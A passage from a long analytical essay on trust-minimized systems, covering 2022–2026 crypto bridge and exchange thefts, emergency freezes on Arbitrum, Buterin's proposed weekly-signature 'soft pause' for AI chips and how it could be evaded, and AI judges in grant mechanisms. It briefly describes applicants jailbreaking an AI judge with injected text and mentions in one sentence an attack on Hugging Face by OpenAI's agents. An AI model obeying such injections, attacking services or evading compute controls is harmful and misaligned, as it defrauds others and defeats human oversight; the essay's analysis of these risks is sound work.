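| Ronin, a video game's bridge (2022) | Five of nine key holders | One company that could sign for five | Almost $620 million | That company and its investors |
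| Wormhole, a bridge (2022) | Thirteen of nineteen key holders | The code that checked their signatures | About $320 million | Jump Crypto, a trading firm |
| Bybit, an exchange (2025) | Several employees who approve each transfer | The software that showed them what they were signing | About $1.5 billion | Bybit |
| KelpDAO's bridge (April 2026) | A message contract that nobody can alter | One company's servers | About $292 million | In part, Arbitrum's emergency committee and a rescue plan led by Aave, a lending service |
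| Liquid, a side network for bitcoin (September 2026) | Eleven of fifteen key holders | The software they ran | About $320 million | The attacker returned 85%, and the company Blockstream paid the rest |

The DAO, an investment fund, comes closest to a pure test of code without intermediaries. Under its terms, the code overrode any description of it. In June 2016 someone used a programming error to withdraw the same money repeatedly and took about a third of the fund. The contract held withdrawn ether for several weeks, which gave the community time to argue and then rewrite the ledger. The investors got their money back because enough people agreed to override the code. There was no such agreement after an accident in 2017 locked more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and the community left the ledger unchanged.

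Ronin's bridge had nine keys, but Sky Mavis, which made the game, controlled four and still had an old permission to sign for a fifth, so attackers who got into that one company could empty the bridge. At Wormhole, a flaw in the contract let the attacker pass off a forged approval as coming from the key holders, who had done nothing wrong. Jump Crypto later replaced the stolen money, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack*.

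Bybit is an exchange, so its customers were already relying on an intermediary. But Bybit protected its own reserves with a smart-contract wallet that required approval from several people. The attackers tampered with software from Safe, the wallet's supplier, so the employees approved what looked like a routine transfer, and any extra signers would have seen the same false screen.

### A bridge with one verifier

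KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its owners have deposited to earn staking rewards. It built its bridge on LayerZero, a system for passing messages between blockchains. A contract on one blockchain cannot directly read data from another, so an outside service has to confirm that someone gave up 100 rsETH on the first before a contract on the second releases 100.

The LayerZero contract that delivers these messages is about as trust-minimized as a contract can be. According to LayerZero Labs (2026), nobody, including the company, can upgrade, pause or modify it. But each application chooses which services must confirm its messages, and KelpDAO had reduced its requirement from two services to one, run by LayerZero Labs. The company calls such a service a "decentralized verifier network", though it held all the signing keys for its own.

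In March, attackers tricked one of the company's developers into installing malware. By April they controlled servers that the verifier used to read the blockchain. The servers sent false data to the verifier but correct data to the company's monitoring tools. The verifier confirmed a transfer that had never happened, and the contract released 116,500 rsETH. Two security firms that LayerZero Labs hired attribute the attack to North Korea.

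OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, found no bug in KelpDAO's contracts and wrote that they "performed exactly as written". An audit limited to the code would therefore have missed the danger. LayerZero Labs blames KelpDAO for using a single verifier, while KelpDAO says LayerZero approved it. Both claims, reported in The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*, could be true.

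Before the theft, LayerZero Labs was neutral and signed for whatever arrangement a customer picked. It now refuses to be any application's only verifier. This protects users who never check an application's settings, but it gives the company a say in how its customers design their systems.

### Eleven valid signatures

The larger bridge theft by amount taken was from Liquid, which issues tokens against real bitcoin in a shared wallet. The analytics firm TRM Labs ranked it as the biggest hack of 2026 up to late September, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Adam Back's Blockstream fights for USD 50 million after Liquid hack* (2026). Blockstream, where the slogan "can't be evil" originated, develops Liquid.

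On 6 September an attacker created about 4,000 tokens on Blockstream's Liquid Network with no bitcoin behind them and exchanged them for real bitcoin. Eleven key holders' systems validly signed the withdrawal, as Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network* describes. Nobody had stolen a key. Liquid hides the amounts people pay, so its software must check mathematically that nobody is creating money from nothing. The software stored the results of earlier checks to save time, and a mistake in how it did this let the false tokens through.

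The computer scientist Neha Narula (2026) argues that even 100,000 signers would not have made a meaningful difference. No voting threshold can fix a failure that the signers share. She adds that some computers apparently ran older software without the flaw. Protos reports that one member of the federation, Mempool.space, rejected the block that contained the withdrawal. The differences in software did allow the theft to be caught, but too few signers ran the version that would have stopped it.

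The attacker claimed to be a "white hat", someone who breaks into systems to expose their flaws, and returned about 3,400 bitcoin the next day. Blockstream refused to pay a 10% reward for the remaining 600 or so. By early November it had deposited that amount itself, according to The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026). The system was meant to work without goodwill, but its users got their money back because the attacker returned most of it and Blockstream chose to cover the rest. After these repayments, the KelpDAO theft was the costlier of the two.

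### Losses by year and by cause

Chainalysis, a company that traces blockchain payments, estimated that thieves stole roughly $3.7 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, $1.8 billion in 2023, $2.2 billion in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025. TRM Labs counted $2.9 billion for 2025, in about 150 attacks, so combining figures from different firms doesn't produce a reliable series.

Coin Insider's *PeckShield Reports $268.8M in November Crypto Hack Losses* summarizes the security firm PeckShield's monthly figures for late 2026. October's losses were $6.48 billion, more than Chainalysis counted in any of those four years, and 97% came from one attack on the exchange Binance. November's losses were $268.8 million. About half of that was stolen from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, and the thieves may have converted the money into cryptocurrency afterwards. Such totals are a poor measure of how safe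 contracts are, since one exchange or bank can account for most of the losses.

Protos' *Bridge hacks back in vogue* (2026) lists six bridge thefts in 2022 that came to $1.9 billion, and attributes all but Ronin and Harmony to flaws in smart contracts. Flawed code therefore accounts for about $1.2 billion, and the keys stolen at Ronin and Harmony for about $0.7 billion, of which Harmony lost about $100 million. In the two big cases of 2026, attackers took $320 million through flawed code at Liquid and $292 million through deception and hijacked servers at KelpDAO.

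Protos wrote in May that attackers had mostly moved from exploiting code to deceiving people and tampering with suppliers. The biggest thefts outside bridges fit this description, including those from Bybit, the trading platform Drift ($280 million) and Binance, where an engineer's compromised laptop may have let the attackers in. But four months after Protos wrote this, Liquid lost its bitcoin through an ordinary programming mistake, so code flaws are still a major danger.

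### Keys that can undo a theft

A smart contract's code is fixed, but its developers can include an upgrade key, which lets its holder replace the contract with a new version, or a pause key, which lets its holder stop the contract. KelpDAO's pause key required several people's signatures. The signers used it about 46 minutes after the theft and blocked two further attempts, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026).

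Some networks give such powers to a security council. On Arbitrum, the layer 2 network, any nine of the council's twelve members can replace core contracts at once. They used this power on 21 April 2026, about three days after the KelpDAO theft, when some of the proceeds were on Arbitrum. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The council replaced the contract on Ethereum through which messages enter Arbitrum. The new version could send a transaction in another account's name.
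2. It used this function to move 30,766 ether out of the thief's account without having the thief's key. The ether went to an address that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can unlock.
3. It restored the original contract.

The council rescued about $71 million, roughly a quarter of what the attackers had taken. On Ethereum, this would have required a fork like the one after The DAO. The Paypers' *EU entity may have lost USD 106 million, says ZachXBT* (2026) notes that the issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can freeze them, while ether has no issuer who could. Ether on Arbitrum is less protected, since nine people can move it. A sanctioned judge who kept her savings there would no longer depend on her bank, but she would need those nine people to refuse a government's request.

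Replies on Arbitrum's forum mostly praised the rescue but asked for written rules on when the council may intervene again. One commenter, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that nothing limits the council's power to recovering stolen money. He wanted milestones for giving up that power, because the council is meant for an early stage of the network. The Ethereum Foundation distrusts such plans to decentralize later.

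Members could also misuse the power without meaning to. Contributors to Arbitrum prepared the April transaction, and the council checked and signed it. Bybit's employees were in a similar position when they were deceived into approving a transaction that others had prepared. Attackers who deceived nine council members in the same way could take far more than the council has rescued.

The freeze also led to a court dispute over the ether. According to CoinTurk's *Arbitrum DAO, mahkeme kararıyla 71 milyon dolarlık ETH'yi Aave'ye taşıyacak*, a law firm obtained a restraint on the ether for families who hold $877 million in unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea. The firm argued that whatever North Korea had stolen should go to the families. Aave replied that thieves do not own what they steal. Judge Margaret Garnett, of the federal court in New York, let Arbitrum's token holders vote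 to send the ether to a wallet that Aave's company controls, and said that taking part would not violate the restraint. Aave must hand over the ether if the families win. If nobody but the thief had been able to move the ether, such an order would have done little for the families.

The council used the same method again on 30 October, after the Binance theft. It froze 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-generated article. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that a vote on giving these assets to Binance reached the required turnout in December. By then, a court in Abu Dhabi had approved a six-week deadline for handing over the stolen assets. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) names the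 Arbitrum Foundation among those affected.

The council acted against a thief both times, so there is no evidence of abuse. But the first rescue showed courts and governments that the council can move any account's assets, and the second made it harder to call the first a one-off.

Withdrawal limits require less discretion, because they apply to everyone and nobody has to judge who is a thief. SideSwap, the service that passed Liquid's bitcoin on to the attacker, admitted that it should have checked the size and speed of withdrawals, and Narula recommends "speed bumps" of this kind. If Liquid had let at most 5% of its 4,200 bitcoin leave per day, the attacker could have taken only 210 on the first day. However, a limit only gains time, as The DAO's waiting period did, and somebody still has to be able to repair the system in that time.

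### Confidence machines and hidden power

Legal scholars argued well before the thefts of 2026 that trustless systems move trust. In *Blockchain as a Confidence Machine* (2020), Primavera De Filippi, Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers distinguish trust, which means relying on people while knowing they could let you down, from confidence, which means expecting a system to work as usual without thinking much about the alternatives. They argue that blockchains produce confidence because code and incentives make the outcome predictable. But that confidence depends on the people who write the software, produce the blocks and settle disputes, so users still trust those people indirectly, whether or not they think about it.

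This describes The DAO well. Its investors had confidence in the code until it failed, and then had to trust other people to agree on a fork. It also explains why nobody intervened at KelpDAO. The single verifier was on public record, but people who expect a system to work don't usually look up its settings.

In *Deconstructing "Decentralization"* (2019), Angela Walch argues that the word "decentralized" hides the power of a few developers and miners and helps them avoid responsibility for it. One of her examples is a flaw that could have let attackers create bitcoin from nothing. A small group of Bitcoin developers learned of it in 2018 and released a fix, but at first told the public only about a less serious effect of the flaw. They had a good reason, since a full announcement would have helped attackers before others had installed the fix. Even so, everyone who owned bitcoin depended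 on the developers' skill and honesty, most without ever knowing it.

Walch has proposed that the law treat such developers as fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to put those who rely on them first. Liquid shows the appeal of this proposal. Narula asks whom Liquid's users could have sued if nobody had repaid them, and notes that Blockstream's website promised that the tokens "always verifiably" matched the bitcoin. But a fiduciary duty could scare off volunteers, and it would give courts a way to order changes to the software. The duty suits a company that sells a product better than it suits unpaid contributors to a public protocol.

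### Smaller, visible and replaceable

Careful defenders of trustless systems, including Buterin, claim only that these systems can reduce the trust required and make the trust that remains easier to see and easier to move elsewhere.

Binance is the best example supporters of trust minimization have of why reducing trust matters. Its customers relied on one company for everything, and it lost an estimated $6.3 billion, more than four times as much as Bybit. Repayment makes the comparison less one-sided, because Binance plans to cover the whole loss itself. It obtained a worldwide freezing order from Abu Dhabi's courts, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*, and had recovered or frozen about $2.86 billion by 1 December. A contract has no money of its own to repay victims, so in every bridge theft in the table they depended on a company, a committee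 or the attacker choosing to help.

Defenders have a stronger case when they argue that trustless systems make losses visible. About 850,000 bitcoin vanished from the exchange Mt. Gox between 2011 and 2014, and its customers could not see this from outside. At Liquid, an independent website promptly showed that the reserves were gone, while the official one lagged. Visibility didn't prevent either of the large bridge thefts of 2026, but it limited how long anyone could hide them.

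KelpDAO moved its bridge to Chainlink after the theft, but its users could not replace the verifier themselves.

Finally, defenders argue that many of these systems were never trust-minimized. Ronin, Bybit and KelpDAO each depended on a single company, which breaks the Trustless Manifesto's law against indispensable intermediaries. This is a fair answer for those three but not for The DAO, which had no operator and failed anyway. The argument also becomes empty if defenders decide only after a theft that the system was not trustless, because then no theft could count as evidence against trustless systems.

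### Data that would decide between them

Researchers could avoid that problem by classifying systems in advance by how many people each one depends on, who holds its upgrade and pause keys, and how many independently written versions of its software are in use. Years later they could compare losses. If systems that depended on fewer people lost a smaller share of their deposits, the defenders would be right. If those systems lost as large a share and only the causes differed, trust would have moved rather than shrunk.

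The share of deposits stolen matters more than the total stolen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exchanges hold $400 billion and lose $4 billion in a year, while bridges hold $10 billion and lose $0.5 billion. The exchanges lose eight times as much money, but they lose 1% of deposits while the bridges lose 5%. Money that victims got back should also be subtracted, with a record of who paid it. A few huge thefts dominate any single year, so the comparison would need many years of data. Theft rates from before AI models could find software flaws unaided may not hold afterwards.

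Repair powers need a separate record that lists, for each freeze, who asked for it, how long it took, what share of the money victims recovered and whether the target had stolen anything. It should also include requests that a council refused. If a council had refused a government's demand to freeze a sanctioned person's money, that would be evidence that emergency powers can exist without becoming an ordinary chokepoint. The two freezes on Arbitrum are not evidence of this, because hardly anyone wanted the thieves to keep the money.

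## Whether a limit on AI computing can be neutral: the hardware pause proposal

In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes an emergency power to stop industrial AI chips. The chips would run only as long as three international bodies all kept signing a weekly permission. Any of the three could stop all the chips by not signing, but they could not choose whose chips stopped. Arbitrum's security council, by contrast, can freeze one account and leave every other account alone.

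Buterin would support this "soft pause" only if he became convinced that liability rules were too weak. It would let the world cut its available computing by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks one year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency, and that having the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it.

### How the weekly signature works

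1. Manufacturers build a trusted security module into every industrial-scale AI chip. Consumer hardware gets none.
2. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, sign a message that permits chips to run for another week.
3. Chip owners download the signatures and pass them to their chips, and the modules check them.
4. If any of the three signatures is missing when the week ends, every chip with a module stops.

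The permission expires because an order to stop would be easy to evade. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a stop signal. An expiring permission works even on a chip that is offline in a hidden building.

The signatures would be "device-independent", meaning that the message would not name any chip or owner. If a general obtained the week's signatures for his own data center, they would also work on every other equipped chip in the world. He could still keep them secret, so Buterin suggests optionally having the chips require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain. This option is important because the three bodies could otherwise secretly give the signatures to a favored army or company and let everyone else's chips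 stop. However, it would make the chips depend on the blockchain's validators as well, since they would have to publish the signatures on time.

Other off-switch designs work chip by chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of tiny security blocks into each chip. Each block generates a random one-time number, and the authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number. This prevents anyone from reusing an old license, but it also means the authorizer decides separately about every chip. A signature that works on every chip needs some other protection against reuse, such as a clock inside the chip that its owner cannot turn back.

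Buterin prefers a hardware pause to a legal shutdown because a government that orders companies to switch off can still exempt its own army. With device-independent signatures, no official can grant such an exemption. This argument is convincing for chips that contain the module, but an army could avoid the pause by having chips made without it. Buterin expects random inspections to catch such evasion, though armies are probably the least willing to admit inspectors.

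### What export controls can do that the soft pause cannot

Export controls are designed not to be neutral, since they depend on who has a chip and where it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews ways to check where a chip is, who is using it and for what, all of which governments and companies could introduce within about a year. Other proposals build these distinctions into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses that unlock a fixed amount of computing, so a stolen chip would eventually use up its license. Under the "Secure Chips Agreement" proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), member states could switch off a batch of smuggled chips.

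The soft pause does not help against smugglers, because a stolen chip would run on the same public signatures as any other. A government worried about terrorists would therefore want selective controls as well. This is a danger for Buterin's plan, since a module that can check a general signature could probably check one that names a device if somebody changed its software. Manufacturers could prevent this by fixing the message format permanently in the circuit, but then they could not correct mistakes in the format.

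### Three signatures to run, one refusal to stop

The chips run only if all three bodies sign, which makes this an N of N system, the arrangement Buterin called "dystopian" in his essay on trust models. He accepts it here because a failure stops the chips, and he considers stopping the safer error in a crisis. Any one body can keep a pause in place by refusing to sign.

This arrangement could also cause accidental stops. Suppose each body independently misses 0.1% of weeks, perhaps because of a power cut or a faulty software update. The three bodies must provide 156 signatures a year, and the chance that all of them arrive on time is 0.999^156, or about 86%. That leaves about a 14% chance of at least one accidental worldwide stop within the year.

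A two-of-three rule would nearly eliminate these accidents but make a pause easier to defeat. Suppose also that when a pause is needed, each body has an independent 20% chance of giving in to pressure and signing anyway.

| Signatures needed to run | Accidental stop within a year | A needed pause fails |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 14% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 0.016% | 10.4% |
| One of three | About 1 in 19 million | 48.8% |

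Longer permissions are another way to prevent accidental stops. Petrie recommends making licenses last long enough to restore a broken connection. If each weekly signature were valid for four weeks, a body that missed one would have three weeks to fix the problem. However, a deliberate stop could then take four weeks to begin. Even under Buterin's version it could take seven days, whereas the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted three days. The soft pause suits a danger that builds over months, and stopping a single runaway system would require faster methods.

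A body with the power to stop everything could also abuse it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a related scheme in which several governments jointly set rules for AI chips. All of them must sign any change to the rules, but a majority, or even one government, could extend the existing rules if talks fail. This option is meant to prevent a government from demanding concessions in return for its signature. In the worst case, a government that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips refuses to sign, which disables everyone else's chips.

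Buterin's plan has no such option, because the chips need all three signatures to keep running. If one body refused to sign, nothing in the plan would end the pause after two years. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such a veto, since AI development would then need the consent of every major party. But they expect major states to reject any arrangement that could shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

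The all-or-nothing rule discourages blackmail, because a body that stopped the world's chips to put pressure on one country would also stop its own supporters' chips. But a country with little AI computing would lose little from a pause, so the rule would do little to deter a body under its influence from making the threat.

### Who would still need watching

The chip makers could leave the module out or build in a secret way around it. Aarne and Petrie propose inspectors in the factories and detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 10,000 compromised devices, the chance would be more than 99.99%. The inspectors would still have to recognize the flaw in the sampled device.

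Each body would also have to guard its signing key. A thief would need all three keys to defeat a pause, but if even one key were destroyed, the chips would stop permanently if the matching public keys were hardwired, as they are in Petrie's design. He suggests keeping backups in several places, though each backup could also be stolen. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a theft. This is good security practice, but the bodies could then sign for one batch and not another, which would ruin the soft pause's neutrality.

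Buterin doesn't name the three bodies. They would need to be independent of each other, which rules out three organizations that rely on the same government for money. They would also need to withstand the kind of pressure the United States put on the International Criminal Court. Sanctions that cut off a signing body's access to its bank accounts or email could make it miss a weekly signature, and the threat of sanctions could make it sign.

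Chips already in use are a larger gap because they have no module. For a stop to remove 90% of the world's AI computing, chips with modules must provide 90% of it. If total AI computing doubled every year and every new chip had a module, reaching that share would take a little over three years, and reaching 99% would take more than six and a half. Retiring old chips would shorten both times.

Some of the old chips would be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Satellites reliably spot data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, because of their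 large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. If the owner hides the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection.

Buterin's target leaves room for some hidden chips. If 1% of today's chips, or about 200,000, kept running, one hidden site with 50,000 would not by itself break the target. But that site might be among the most powerful AI facilities in the world, because its large competitors would be switched off. A pause that treated every equipped chip alike would give the biggest advantage to whoever had cheated most beforehand. Consumer graphics cards raise a similar problem, because someone who collected enough of them could keep working legally.

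Finally, attackers can tamper with a chip they own. Petrie proposes redundant security blocks, each controlling a small but essential part of the chip, so that an attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. He calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. His main concern is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, and he treats a national government with its own chip designers as a harder case.

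### How close the hardware is

Designs are well ahead of working devices. The most general design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described for ARIA, a British research agency. It would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip's inputs and outputs. That processor could confirm facts about the chip's work without revealing trade secrets, or block work that broke agreed rules. The researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but say strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years to develop.

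Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. He cites an estimate that controls inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. The soft pause is less demanding than some of these controls because a module that checks signatures doesn't have to count a chip's operations, but the module still has to resist tampering. If the estimate is right, the pause would be ready in five and a half to eight years. Buterin proposed it in response to critics who thought superintelligence might be six years away, so it could easily come too late for that scenario.

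Ansari also argues that governments, like nuclear inspectors, should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than wait for hardware that nobody can break. This standard works less well for the soft pause, because evidence of tampering can support sanctions against a country that cheats, but it doesn't switch off the chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are similarly cautious. They outline six separate ways to check compliance, including features inside chips, devices attached to them, whistleblower programs and spying. They expect states could get around the technical methods until research advances substantially. Methods that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

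Governments could also cut off electricity to data centers. This needs no new hardware, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a reliable last resort once the chips are in monitored facilities. But whoever controls the power can spare a favored data center, which is the kind of exemption Buterin wants to prevent.

Buterin's emphasis has shifted. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on large AI data centers, Buterin objected that it could hurt smaller projects and that emergency controls on computing should come first, according to Inshorts' *Vitalik Buterin rejects Sanders' call to pause AI data centres*. In November 2026 he defended the movement against new data centers. One advantage of a construction ban is that governments can impose it with the tools they already have.

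### The proposal under the four rules

The weekly signature follows Buterin's rules for credible neutrality better than the institutions around it do.

| Rule | The signature | The institutions around it |
|---|---|---|
| No specific people or outcomes | Passes: it names no chip or owner | Fails in part: somebody picks three bodies and gives them lasting power |
| Open and verifiable | Passes if the chips require publication | Passes in part: the design can be public, but few people can inspect factories or military sites |
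| Simple | Passes: the answer is yes or no | Fails in part: somebody must define an industrial chip |
| Rarely changed | Passes if the keys and format are permanent | Fails in part: the definition needs updating as chips improve |

Favoritism would be easiest to hide in the definition of an industrial chip. A company that sells chips just below the limit would gain customers who wanted hardware that nobody could pause. This is a realistic concern because chipmakers have already designed products to fall just under US export limits.

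Treating all chips equally also means restricting safe and dangerous uses alike. It would stop a hospital from reading scans with AI as well as a laboratory from training a dangerous model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict AI training and dangerous research but preserve today's safe applications. That would do less harm, but somebody would have to judge which applications are safe. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest, as a middle course, letting chips whose permission has expired keep working in small groups, so that many modest services could continue without individual approval. They warn that this would be technically very difficult, partly because nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the permanent rules.

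### What a pilot could test

A chokepoint can be neutral, because neutrality and trust minimization are separate ideals. The three bodies would resemble an honest referee who can stop the match but cannot award a goal. Under the soft pause, they could choose when to stop computing but not whom to stop. That is a reasonable compromise if runaway AI is a serious danger, since a wrongful stop can end as soon as all three bodies sign again. It is a poor one if the most powerful armies keep chips without modules, because the pause would then weaken everyone else.

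A pilot could start with a few thousand chips in data centers in several countries. A year of weekly signatures would be too few to show that each body misses less than 0.1% of them. To support that claim with 95% confidence, each body would have to produce about 3,000 signatures without a miss, which would take about 18 weeks at one signature an hour. The pilot would measure technical faults, but not how the bodies behave under political pressure.

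Baker and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which friendly experts try to defeat a system. One team could be given a large budget to try to run chips without signatures, while another tried to hide a working cluster from inspectors. The bodies could then withhold their signatures for an announced day while inspectors measured how far each site's power use fell. If governments let inspectors take these measurements at military data centers, that would be good evidence that the rule could bind everyone. If they refused, the soft pause would have the same military exemption as the laws Buterin wanted to improve on.

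## Whether AI can take part in neutral decision mechanisms

Buterin wants to be able to stop AI in an emergency, but he also hopes it can make neutral mechanisms work better. In February 2026 he argued that prediction markets (where people bet on an outcome), quadratic voting and similar designs had struggled because people have limited attention. HODL FM quotes him as saying that language models "massively scale human judgement". A foundation whose staff cannot read 5,000 grant applications could have an AI read them. But somebody built and chose that AI, so applicants would need a reason to believe that it did not favor anyone. How strong a reason they need depends on the AI's role.

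### From participant to rule

*Prospects and Challenges of Crypto+AI Applications* (Buterin, January 2024) divides the uses of AI in blockchain systems into four categories. AI can be a player in a mechanism, the interface through which people use it, part of its rules, or its objective, where the mechanism exists to produce an AI that people can trust. Buterin thought AI players were "the easiest to get right" (quoted in The Block, *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap*) and urged extreme caution about putting AI in the rules.

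Only the first three uses affect how a mechanism decides. It helps to split the third in two, because an AI judge whose rulings people can appeal is less dangerous than one whose rulings are final.

| Role | Example | Who bears the cost of a biased answer | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | A bot that trades in a prediction market | Mostly its owner | Rivals who profit by correcting it |
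| Adviser or delegate | A wallet assistant that warns of fraud, or a program that votes for its owner | Its user | The user can overrule or replace it |
| Judge | A model that decides whether a freelancer's work is acceptable | Both parties to the dispute | An appeal, if there is one |
| Rule | A contract that pays out whatever a model decides | Everyone | Nothing inside the mechanism |

A biased AI participant does not make a mechanism less neutral, just as a greedy bidder does not make an auction less neutral. Bots have traded on blockchain exchanges under the same rules as people for nearly a decade, although equal rules may not reassure people if bots become far more capable than everyone else. When an AI advises a user, its bias can harm that user. Buterin considers a wallet with only an AI interface too risky for now, because a fraudster can install the same open-source wallet and refine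 a scam until the assistant stops objecting. When an AI serves as a judge or as one of the mechanism's rules, its errors affect people who never chose it.

### Why a single AI judge fails

Suppose a foundation lets one language model divide $1 million among applicants. The model reads their websites, code and documents, so each applicant can write part of its input. Buterin warned in September 2025 that people would insert a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its instructions) plus "gimme all the money" wherever they could, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*. A human reviewer would recognize the trick, but a language model takes in the foundation's instructions and the applicant's text together and may follow the applicant's text instead.

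Publishing the model would let outsiders check it, but it would also let attackers test manipulated applications on it privately. If one such application in 1,000 fools the model, an attacker who tries 5,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then submit only that one.

Hiding the model makes rehearsal harder, but then applicants must trust the operator's account of what it does, as bidders must trust an auctioneer who alone sees the bids. Attackers can also practice on a substitute, because an input designed to fool one model often fools another trained for the same task, according to 2016 research cited by Buterin. He concludes that a hidden model also needs strict limits on who may query it and how often. Whoever sets those limits becomes a gatekeeper. Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to confirm that they are human, has its model accept only images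 signed by its own cameras. But researchers have deceived face recognition systems with patches and jewelry worn on the face.

Buterin thinks it would be a bad idea to expand the use of AI judges now, but he does not reject them on principle. Social media companies already use them to promote and demote posts, with little accountability, and he thinks cryptography could make these existing judges easier to check.

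### Proving which model ran

An operator can keep a model secret and publish its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. With each decision, the operator adds a zero-knowledge proof that the model with that fingerprint produced this output from this input. Outsiders then know that the operator did not switch to a harsher model for an applicant it disliked.

These proofs take much more computing than the decision itself. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, with simpler "nonlinear" operations in between. In January 2024 Buterin put the overhead at less than 4 times for the multiplication but about 200 times for the nonlinear layers, and hoped that research would greatly reduce the second figure. If nonlinear operations made up 1% of the work, the total at those rates would be 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 200, or about 6 times the original computing. If they made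 up 5%, it would be about 14 times. A 14-fold increase would raise the cost of a 10-cent grant decision to $1.40, which a foundation could easily pay, but a social network could not afford the same increase for every post.

A proof that a model ran correctly doesn't show that it decided well. If an attacker jailbreaks the model into awarding them money, the proof will still confirm that the model made that decision. The proof also doesn't show whether an applicant's documents were true, whether someone tampered with the training data, or whether the model's values favor some applicants over others.

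Buterin suggests a partial remedy for social networks, which could publish the proofs immediately and the model after a delay of perhaps a year. Users could then confirm the fingerprint and test the model for bias, while attackers would be testing their methods on a model no longer in use. This would suit ranking posts better than awarding grants, since exposing a biased grant a year later does not return the money.

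### Competing models and human spot checks

Buterin prefers to let many AI models compete and have people check a sample of the results, so that AI does most of the work and humans direct it. The most developed attempt at this is deep funding, a method for paying open-source developers, which has four steps in its original form.

1. Organizers draw a dependency graph, a map of which software relies on which. Ethereum is at the top, followed by projects such as the programming language Solidity and then by the code those projects use. Each link has a weight, the share of the credit that flows along it. Each project also has an originality score, the share it keeps for its own work. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, suggest that Solidity might keep 80%, but the Brave browser only 20% because it is built on Chromium.
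2. Anyone may submit a model that fills in the weights.
3. Jurors answer small questions about randomly chosen pairs: which of these two projects is more valuable to Ethereum, and how many times more?
4. Organizers compare the models with the jurors' answers. The models that agree best determine the weights for the whole graph, including projects that no juror examined.

Suppose projects A, B and C share $100,000. Model X proposes to give them 60%, 30% and 10%, while model Y proposes 40%, 30% and 30%. The jurors answer one question and say that A is worth three times as much as C. Model X's split implies a ratio of six, and model Y's a ratio of one and a third. A blend of 62.5% of X and 37.5% of Y matches the jurors' ratio exactly, so A gets $52,500, C gets $17,500, and B gets $30,000 even though the jurors never looked at it. If A's originality score is 80%, it keeps $42,000 and passes $10,500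 to the projects it depends on.

The organizers might instead use only the better model, but which one is better depends on how they measure error. By ratio, X is off by a factor of 2 and Y by a factor of 2.25, so X wins and C gets $10,000. By subtraction, X is off by 3 and Y by about 1.7, so Y wins and C gets $30,000. Neither formula mentions a recipient, yet anyone who had seen the answers could triple C's grant by choosing subtraction over ratio. Organizers therefore need to choose the formula before the jurors vote.

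### What the rounds produced

According to Gitcoin, which funds open-source work, the first pilot set aside $170,000 for software projects, $40,000 for the models that best matched the jury and $40,000 for interesting open-source entries. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update by the organizers of a later round, reports that in a trial in late 2025, expert jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 projects, and the best of 30 models divided the money.

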